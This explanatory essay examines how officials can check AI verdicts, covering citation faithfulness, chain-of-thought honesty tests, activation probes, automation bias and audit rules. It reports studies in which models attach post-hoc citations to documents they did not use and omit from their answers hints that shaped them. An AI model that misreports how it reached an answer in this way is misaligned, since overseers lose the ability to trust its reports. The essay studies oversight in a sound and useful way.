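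Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, one matching piece of a biography of the singer Celine Dion is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Many pages could contain those words, and the model may have learned the fact from any of them or from pages that worded it differently. It may also have produced a common phrase without copying it. The tool also misses sources that use other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on computer code with renamed variables and found that, for passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

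Even a perfect tracing tool wouldn't help with a model whose training data is unpublished, but the regulator could use the same kind of index on the incident reports. The file of reports is about 15,000 times smaller than OLMo's training data, and an exact search would find any phrase quoted in the verdict almost immediately.

### Citations that the model did not use

A citation is *faithful* if the cited document supports the statement and also helped to produce it. Citation precision measures only the support. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) looked for *post-rationalisation*, in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a document that seems to fit. They added a few words from an answer by Command R+, a model built to cite sources, to a document unrelated to the statement, and ran the model again.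 It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant to the question but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and a control. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still available.

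For relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved in 14%, 9% and 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on a set of web questions. The control matters most for documents already cited for something else, because the model cited 79% to 90% of them after the change but had cited all of them before any text was added. The 55% in the earlier experiment is therefore hard to interpret. A stricter count still found an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points for these documents.

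Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct answers. This training didn't make citations more faithful, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven points.

The cause may lie in how models decide to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They then copied activations from one run into the other (*activation patching*) to see which ones switched the citation on or off. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The activations at the answer were not among the most decisive, so citing seems to be partly separate from answering. The study covered short factual questions and one small model, and larger models may work differently.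 But incident reports are full of repeated names and stock phrases, so a citation based on matching words could easily go to the wrong report.

### Stated reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

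The results have varied widely. A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested open models, found an overall mention rate of 82.6% with one automated grader and 69.7% with another. The two graders differed by 43 points on hints that appealed to the user's own opinion, so any figure for honesty depends partly on the grader.

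In the same experiments, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer was much larger. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A regulator who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the reasoning, and should ask the operator for the full reasoning text.

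*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are too harsh because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also notes that a model may mention a hint in a final comparison even though the hint had no effect. The regulator can avoid this dispute by asking for the instructions the operator gave the system. If they include a line such as "the manufacturer considers the device safe", the operator can delete it and run the system again on a sample. A changed answer is better evidence of the line's influence than anything the model writes about itself.

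### Reading reliability from the activations

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts something about a model's output from its activations. Researchers build one by recording the activations as the model processes statements known to be true or false, then fitting a weighted sum of those activations that separates the two groups. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that classified clear truths and lies with 94% accuracy using activations from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B.

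Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probes scored at least 0.997 on one benchmark and between 0.904 and 0.925 on the hardest.

Some evidence indicates that a model can hold the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly in one test, and a probe found the correct value in the model's activations 73.9% of the time. This suggests that some errors happen because the model fails to use information it has.

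Other results are less encouraging. A detector in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), calibrated on fifty general questions, scored only 0.693. The same paper cites Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes work on tasks like those they were trained on but fail on different ones. A probe trained on trivia may therefore be useless on incident reports. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that probes could predict success before a model began to answer, but did worse when the model reasoned at length. In one such setting, a linear probe scored 0.64.

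A probe can also pick up the wrong signal. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the length of a programming task alone predicted better than chance whether the model would solve it. A probe could score well by measuring length, so the researchers also tested their probe after subtracting the part of each activation that length could explain. On the regulator's file, a probe might learn to flag long reports instead of misread ones.

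Even a good probe would flag too many reports to read. Suppose the system has misread 10,000 of the million reports, and a probe flags 80% of those and 15% of the rest. It would flag 156,500 reports, and about one in twenty of them would be a real error, five times the rate in the whole file. The regulator could therefore draw a larger share of the random sample from the flagged reports. The probe would not flag a report that the software failed to extract, because that report would produce no activations.

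### Summarising the collection with internal features

Interpretability researchers have also begun to use models' activations to study large collections of text. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match ideas people can name, such as "apology" or "battery". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes documents by their active features and uses those features to compare whole collections. The paper reports that this method found larger differences between collections than language models did, at a half to an eighth of the cost.

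The regulator could compare this year's reports with last year's, or the 900,000 reports the system set aside with the 100,000 it kept. If a feature for resuscitation were common among the reports set aside, a person could read the ones where it was strongest. The comparison covers all the reports, and no one has to guess the right search words. However, a single death report would hardly change the totals, and if no feature corresponds to indirect descriptions of death, the comparison won't reveal those reports.

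### What a reviewer could use by evening

The methods differ most in what the reviewer needs access to. A method that reads activations requires the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, which developers of the leading commercial models don't release.

| Method | Time | Access needed | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting, editing, reversing or repeating | Minutes on a small set | Ability to ask questions | A change is informative, but agreement is weak evidence |
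| Reading the stated reasoning | Minutes | Full reasoning text | Mentions of a known influence range from about 25% to over 90% |
| Attribution by random deletion | About 32 runs, at once if possible | Probabilities of the model's answers | Predicts deletions well, but can't separate the reports from training |
| Exact search of training data | Seconds, once someone has built the index | All the training data | Reliable for exact wording, but not for causes |
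| Influence functions | Impractical for trillions of tokens | Weights and training data | Sometimes a weak match with real retraining |
| Linear probes | Fast, after preparation on similar cases | Weights | AUROC from 0.64 to above 0.99, with poor transfer to new tasks |
| Comparing internal features | One pass over the file, after preparation | Weights of any suitable open model | Promising results from one research group |

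A regulator with a commercial system and no preparation could use the first two methods that evening, and perhaps the third if the operator helped. The most precise measurements come from small open models, whose internals researchers can examine, but a regulator might not choose one of these models to read a million reports.

### A faithful citation of a wrong record

Suppose the conclusion that the failure rate is falling depends on a letter from the manufacturer. Last year, 2,000 of 100,000 devices failed, or 2%. This year 1,800 failed, and according to the letter 150,000 are in use, so the rate seems to have fallen to 1.2%. But hospitals have returned half the devices since the letter was written, so the true rate is 1,800 out of 75,000, or 2.4%.

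The system cites the letter and did use it. If the regulator deletes the letter, the conclusion disappears, so attribution gives the letter a high score. The stated reasoning mentions the letter, and every repeated run gives the same result. A probe may find no sign of an error, because the model copied the figure correctly. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can come with a correct citation to a document that contains false information.

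Interpretability researchers could fairly reply that their method worked. From a million reports and a pile of correspondence, it picked out one letter that could reverse the conclusion if the letter is wrong. A person can check one letter before evening, which makes this result more useful than a list of 15,000 citations. But the regulator still has to phone the hospitals, because the model contains no record of how many devices they have sent back.

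## The case for checking before the emergency

A regulator who phones hospitals on the afternoon of the decision to ask how many devices they have returned could have phoned them well before then. Some legal scholars and safety engineers think most checking should happen that early. They argue that a reviewer can rarely find a mistake in the last hour, and that the reviewer's signature may even do harm by making a weak system look supervised.

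### Why a last-minute signature may add little

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies, more than half of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that staff can overrule it, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining the word. Green's argument against all of them runs roughly as follows:

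1. A government buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do.
2. Judging whether one of its predictions is right is harder than making the prediction oneself.
3. The staff who supervise the algorithm therefore can't reliably catch its mistakes.
4. The policies still allow the government to use it, on the condition that staff supervise it.
5. Governments therefore adopt algorithms that they would not trust alone, and the supervision doesn't make them safe.

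The second step is the weakest when applied to the regulator. Green writes mainly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which no document can settle at the time. The step hardly applies to the overheating claim, which anyone can settle by reading a report, but it applies fully to the claim that no report shows a death.

Green also rejects the idea that frequent overruling shows good review. Some European guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often, and Colorado's new rules give an employer credit for having overruled its system. Green argues that officials who distrust an algorithm enough to overrule it often should improve it or stop using it.

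In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of rearrest. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that if the score can change a sentence, the judge's independence is no longer a safeguard.

Green concedes that better training and design may help, but says how much they would help is an open question. One promising method is to have people write down their own conclusion before they see the AI system's. The regulator's staff could do that for a few hundred reports but not for the whole file.

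### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the term for people who work with automated systems. According to Naito's summary of her argument in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the responsibility without having kept meaningful control. The people who chose the system, its data and the deadline are then shielded from that responsibility.

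Green describes a case of this in Detroit, where police arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use such a system.

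The officers are an imperfect example of blameless people, though, because the match was plainly wrong and Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. If signers never faced blame, they would also have less reason to check. It seems fairer to judge signers by what they had the time and means to find out. An official would deserve blame for ignoring a death described in one of the twelve cited reports, but not for missing a single line in the 900,000 reports that were set aside.

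Lawyers have proposed moving some of the liability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures are often outside the control of the person in the loop, and that British and EU law should account for this to avoid "scapegoating". *Humans Outside the Loop* points to contracts that limit the liability of companies that make AI products, and proposes shifting liability from the person in the loop to the people outside the loop.

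Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, focus more on what the person is there to do than on who pays. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They say policymakers fall into it when they respond to a machine's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. The combination has faults that neither would have alone. An earlier version of *Humans in the Loop* advises regulators to first decide what role the human should play, then write rules that let the human succeed in it, as existing law does for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

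The official who signs in the device case might be there to catch errors, to slow the decision down or to answer to the public for it. Catching errors takes time and access to the original reports. The official can answer to the public without either, but must have the power to say no. An agency that hasn't decided which of these it wants will probably set a deadline and supply a form without making sure the official has the time, access or power the role needs.

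### When reviewers run out of time

Even a reviewer with a clear job can have too much of it. Naito puts the condition for real review in one line. If *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time each one needs, and *C* the time that reviewers have, then

V × L ≤ C

Suppose an agency uses its system for many devices and receives 200 verdicts a week. Each verdict takes three hours to check, so checking them all would take 600 hours. The agency's five inspectors have 30 hours each, or 150 in total, so they can check 50 verdicts properly or give all 200 a quarter of the time they need. If 5% of the verdicts are wrong, ten wrong ones arrive each week. Inspectors who check a random 50 and catch every error in them will typically find two or three and let through seven or eight. The agency will record only the errors they found, so the system will look more accurate than it is.

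Evidence from patent offices suggests that people work differently when time is short. Naito reports that when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. In war, people can have even less time. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the recent war with Iran, would leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That assumes decisions are made one at a time, and ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per decision.

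Hiring more reviewers helps less than one might expect if the work grows at a compound rate. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them 2.6 more years before they fall behind (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Permanently cutting the work by 95% would give them 11.4 more years. Naito therefore proposes capping the amount of material that enters review, using things a program can count, such as pages and citations. In simulations based on assumed growth rates, the cap adds a median of three years before reviewers fall behind.

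Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it only where anyone can submit material and no mechanical test can settle whether it is right. A regulator can't turn away incident reports, but it controls how many verdicts it asks for. Even a single verdict can exceed the limit, though, if it includes an absence claim.

Naito also rejects using a second AI system as the reviewer, because someone would have to verify that system too. This objection is right if the verification has to happen the same evening. But the agency can test both systems on cases whose answers it knows if it has months to do so.

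### What to settle in advance

None of these authors sets out a complete programme for a case like the regulator's, but together their proposals suggest five preparations.

- **Test the system on past cases with known answers.** Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is accurate at the task in question before adopting it, and to publish the justification for public review and approval. He would also have it show that the planned human oversight works. The regulator could run the system on files about older devices whose faults investigators later established, and see whether inspectors notice when someone has altered a verdict.
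- **State which verdicts the system may give.** Automated air defences can fire without a person's approval, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand, as War on the Rocks points out. The regulator could let the system report overheating if it gives report numbers. It could forbid "none shows a death" and accept only "the search found none", with the share of known deaths that the same search found in tests.
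- **Repair and date the source records.** Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data at unprecedented speed and scale. The agency could rescan unreadable pages as they arrive, link follow-up entries to the first report, and ask hospitals every quarter how many devices they have in use. The manufacturer's outdated letter would then have carried a date and a newer figure beside it.
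- **Fix the threshold for action.** The agency might decide in January to halt sales after one confirmed death caused by the device, or if more than 2% of devices fail in a year. Officials who choose the threshold after they see the verdict can choose one that fits what they already wanted to do.
- **Keep logs of what the system saw.** After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, War on the Rocks recalls, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. Nobody can do that for an AI system unless it has recorded the model version, its instructions, the reports it loaded and those it failed to read. The same log can protect the signer, because it shows whether the mistake was visible when they signed.

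### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that the tests go well, and the agency wonders whether it can stop reviewing some verdicts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on whether AI really saves time, gives a rule for this. An audit here is a full check of one output against the truth. If an agency can tolerate an error rate of *q*, it should first obtain about 3/*q* audits without a single error, on that kind of task. This is the rule of three turned round, with the agency choosing the limit first and working out the number of audits from it:

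number of clean audits ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

For a tolerable rate of 5% the agency needs about 60 clean audits, for 1% about 300, and for 0.1% about 3,000.

A hundred seeded death reports test only how well the system reads single reports. Before an agency can skip reviewing the system's whole verdicts, it needs to test the system on whole cases where the correct verdict is known. An agency that has investigated 40 devices can run 40 such tests, and even if the system passes them all, it may still be wrong up to 7.2% of the time. The agency could make more tests by planting different reports in the same 40 files, but those tests would not be independent. Lijo raises the same concern about 140 clean results drawn from only 20 sets of company filings.

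Good systems can also fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerable 1%, will get through 300 audits without an error only 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). A system with an error rate of 0.1% will do so 74% of the time. If exactly one of the 300 audits finds an error, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. If the operator then fixes the fault, the audit count restarts at zero.

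To find out what error rate is tolerable, Lijo compares the cost of checking with the cost of a missed error. In a simple model of checking as a search, review stops being worthwhile below

q = κ ÷ (c − R)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* is the cost of missing it, and *R* is the time needed to repair it once found. With 5, 600 and 10 minutes, *q* is 0.85%, which takes 352 clean audits to establish.

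If finding an error takes the regulator five hours on average, and a missed one does damage equal to 10,000 hours of work, *q* is about 0.05% and the agency needs 6,000 clean audits. Counting a patient's death in hours is crude, but a higher figure would only increase the number of audits needed. No device regulator is likely to have 6,000 closed investigations to test on. So in practice, the rule can free inspectors from checking routine verdicts, such as sorting complaints by type, and leave them more time for the few where an error could kill someone.

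### When the result expires

Three hundred clean audits are a sample of what one system did with one kind of task. The agency has no sample of the changed system if the supplier replaces the model, or if the operator changes the instructions, the scanning software or the way the system divides up the file. A newer model may well be better on average, but it may fail on cases that the old one handled. Gemma's erratic results at counting records show how little anyone can infer from a good result when conditions change even slightly.

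The agency can ask the operator to keep the model fixed, or run the tests again after every change. At about $2,400 for each file of a million reports, 300 tests would cost about $720,000, though most old files would be smaller and so cost less. The answers have to stay secret, because if the operator can adjust the system until it passes, the results won't show how well it handles new files.

The audit result no longer holds in a new kind of emergency, even if the system hasn't changed. Suppose the system is wrong in 0.1% of ordinary cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones, and that one past case in 200 was unfamiliar. Its overall error rate on past cases is then 0.25%, and it has almost an even chance of getting through 300 audits without an error. If half of all urgent cases are unfamiliar, it will be wrong in about 15% of urgent cases, which are the ones where the agency most wants to rely on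 the certificate.

Agencies can notice some of this by continuing to audit a random share of verdicts after they start using a system, but it is uncertain whether they will. For *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three said they did not know. Four had not identified any operational risks.

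An answer of "don't know" doesn't necessarily mean "no", and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that the director of the review told NPR some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey dates from the summer of 2025 and covered ten of at least 378 projects, so it can't show how common the problem is. The staffing figures are harder to dismiss. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office that promotes responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the department's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. The department accepted GAO's recommendations, but officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

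These figures show a weakness in the case for early checking. Its supporters doubt that a hurried official will read the evidence, but they rely on an institution to test, monitor and repair a system for years when nothing seems urgent. Such work is easy to cancel. Crootof writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after August 2022, and that it eliminated the positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

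### Knowledge that is in no record

The best argument for keeping a person at the end of the process is that emergencies often differ from past cases, and someone may know something that no document contains. Green himself explains that governments give judges and social workers discretion because fixed rules can't adapt to situations nobody foresaw.

In a military example from War on the Rocks, a system finds a senior enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But the commander is in secret talks about a ceasefire, the compound is near a site of great cultural importance, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Someone has to weigh the chance of killing him against the near-certain collapse of the talks, and no past case with a known answer will settle the question. In the device case, a surgeon may have phoned the agency that morning about a death the hospital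 has not yet reported.

Green can accept much of this. He would have people make the decisions that need discretion, and use an algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps. He objects to relying on the same people for quality control. Discretion also helps only if someone who knows the relevant facts is present. The officer who approves the strike may never have heard of the talks, and the inspector who took the surgeon's call may have gone home. An agency can also prepare for that by deciding whom to phone and by having the signer ask whether the case is unlike the ones tested and whether anyone knows something that isn't in the file.

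People under pressure can also fail to use information that is in front of them. Crootof recounts that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* marked an Iranian airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. Other data contradicted the symbol, since a fighter is about half the size of an airliner, but the crew shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

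## Do hurried reviewers catch AI errors?

The crew of the *Vincennes* followed a machine when other data contradicted it. How often people do this matters to the dispute over whether to show the regulator the evidence or test the system months earlier, because evidence only helps if a person in a hurry can recognise that the verdict is wrong. Green, among others, doubts that people can. Researchers have studied this by giving people AI answers, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept.

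### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice, can lead to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. The regulator would make one by halting sales over twelve reports that turn out to describe a hot storeroom. An *omission error* is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The regulator would make this error by not looking for deaths after the system reported none.

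Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, explain that when software wrongly marks suspicious areas on mammograms, people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. They tried warning participants beforehand about the software's faults. A stronger warning with instructions reduced the problem, but a mild one made no difference, so a standard disclaimer under the regulator's verdict would probably do little.

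### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked alone and, two weeks later, judged the same images with an AI system's estimate beside each one. For half the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

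An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 (7%) of the 560 estimates made with the AI. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 cases each), but time pressure seemed to make the mistakes worse. In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it, although there were too few cases for a firm conclusion.

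The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so it doesn't measure the chance that an expert will accept a wrong answer. It may also be too high as a measure of the AI's influence. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, so some of the 38 estimates might have changed anyway.

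With the AI's help, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But following the AI moved more judgements to the wrong side of the 25% cutoff (38) than to the right side (29), and that cutoff determines whether a laboratory can rely on the test.

A person can also be influenced by advice without accepting it. In *anchoring*, a number someone has seen pulls their own estimate towards it. If *I* is a person's first estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight they gave the advice is

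w = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the AI's estimate has a weight of 0.5. On a closely related measure, the average weight was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. An inspector who wants an independent estimate of the failure rate should therefore make it before looking at the system's figure.

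### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that order matters when people are in a hurry. In the online study, 316 people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying rules to a list of symptoms. Randomly chosen participants saw two clocks, one for the 20-minute session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one, which earned half a point, 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Over-reliance here means the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that people followed.

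| | Average score, no clocks | Average score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance on the AI by 18 points among people who saw its advice before answering. The rise was smaller and only marginal among those who had to answer first. Under time pressure, answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle, an increase of about a third.

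The two groups scored almost the same, because people who readily accept bad advice also readily accept good advice. Time pressure hurt people working without AI the most. They scored 0.51, well below the 0.70 the AI would have scored alone, so it was reasonable for a hurried person to rely on it. But an average score is the wrong measure for the regulator if accepting one wrong verdict does far more harm than questioning several correct ones.

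In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched time pressure on and off every five minutes and found no significant rise in over-reliance on the AI. However, people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. Reviewers who regularly rush routine checks may likewise fail to slow down for an important one.

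People also differed consistently in how much they relied on the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who relied on it most scored 55% when they saw its advice first and 70% when they gave their own answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an agency could find out which of its inspectors most need to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

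The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues describe, found that people usually relied less on an AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider after seeing it. Participants had already chosen an answer, and perhaps didn't have time to change it.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) also supports deciding first. Participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, than those who saw the marks from the start.

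Another approach is to give people part of the question and withhold the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model was unsure, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the model's leading answers helped people when the model was right but gave them no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. An inspector could likewise decide whether a report describes a death before seeing how the system classified it.

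### Checking figures against a table

Reviewers in a much larger experiment had the evidence in front of them and no time limit. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and modelled the mistakes on those of real language models. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect.

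The reviewers caught 82% of typing errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. They were much better at comparing two numbers than at judging whether a number fit a definition. Inspectors could have a similar problem with the overheating reports. They will easily see that a report contains the word "hot", but may struggle to decide whether the incident meets the agency's definition of a device failure.

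Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and neither did whether the AI's first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other half.

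Some participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who distrusted it caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. They also had no group that worked without suggestions, so we don't know how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

Participants spent the same average time, 55 seconds, on figures they judged correctly as on those they got wrong. This casts doubt on rules, such as Colorado's, that treat time spent as evidence of a real review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, similarly found that no single behaviour reliably marked good or bad oversight. Some of its participants kept interacting with an AI system without really thinking about its answers.

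Reviewers can miss most errors even when they have professional knowledge. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of planted omissions.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first showed this by cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, which raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

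The main cause is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain this with two quantities from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of real targets that a person reports, and *F* the share of harmless items they report by mistake. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

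- sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Suppose a reader misses 7% of death reports and wrongly flags 7% of the others. If the reader becomes more reluctant to flag anything but can still tell the reports apart equally well, misses can rise to 30% while false alarms fall to 0.8%. The reader may feel they are being more careful. People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

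This makes a clean random sample weaker evidence. If the reader misses 30% of the reports that matter, the upper limit after 1,500 clean reports is about 2,600 missed reports instead of 1,800. The percentages come from searches of images, which often take only seconds, so they may not apply to someone who spends a minute reading each report.

The effect also makes it harder to review a good AI system. Naito argues that as a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become rarer and easier to miss, so checking its output can take more work. Even so, fewer errors would get past the reviewer of a more accurate system. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer would miss 3.5 errors per hundred answers from a system that is wrong half the time, and 0.3 from a system that is wrong 1% of the time. But the reviewer of the better system would catch only 0.7 errors per hundred answers, and an agency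 might reasonably ask whether that justifies the reviewer's salary.

Adding reviewers helps only if the agency combines their answers sensibly. In one part of *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), 10% of the items were targets. Individuals missed more than half of these, and pooling more people's judgements did not reduce the misses. If three readers each miss 55% of death reports independently, a majority vote will miss 57%. If a flag from any one reader triggers a second look, only 17% will get past all three. Majority voting makes more sense for settling a dispute over one report than for searching through thousands of them.

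Other remedies have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes missed targets to drifting attention, which may be why slowing people down doesn't help.

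Feedback can also make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each item whether they had been right. People who are told again and again that there was nothing to find learn to expect nothing. The agency could therefore start readers with a short batch full of known death reports, tell them after each report whether they were right, and then give no feedback during the real sample. A few more false alarms would take only a minute or so each.

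### Reviewers who expect few errors

Telling people that a system is reliable could do harm if they search less carefully when they expect to find little. Lijo tested this in an experiment, but the reviewers were all sessions of one language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Lijo makes clear that the results are not direct evidence about people.

Each reviewer received a brief with nine financial figures, some copied or calculated from company filings, and could look up the original entries. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that got through as 600 minutes lost. In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who were told this rate let no errors through. When Lijo told reviewers the rate was 3%, 29 out of 40 checked nothing, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs.

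The misled reviewers weren't careless by the standard they had been given, because a full check took 27 minutes, while an error rate of 3% implied an expected loss of only 18 minutes (3% of 600). Every reviewer that looked up an entry showing that the figure was wrong corrected the figure. When Lijo told 40 reviewers in a further test to treat the 3% as unverified, 26 noted that it was unverified but then checked nothing.

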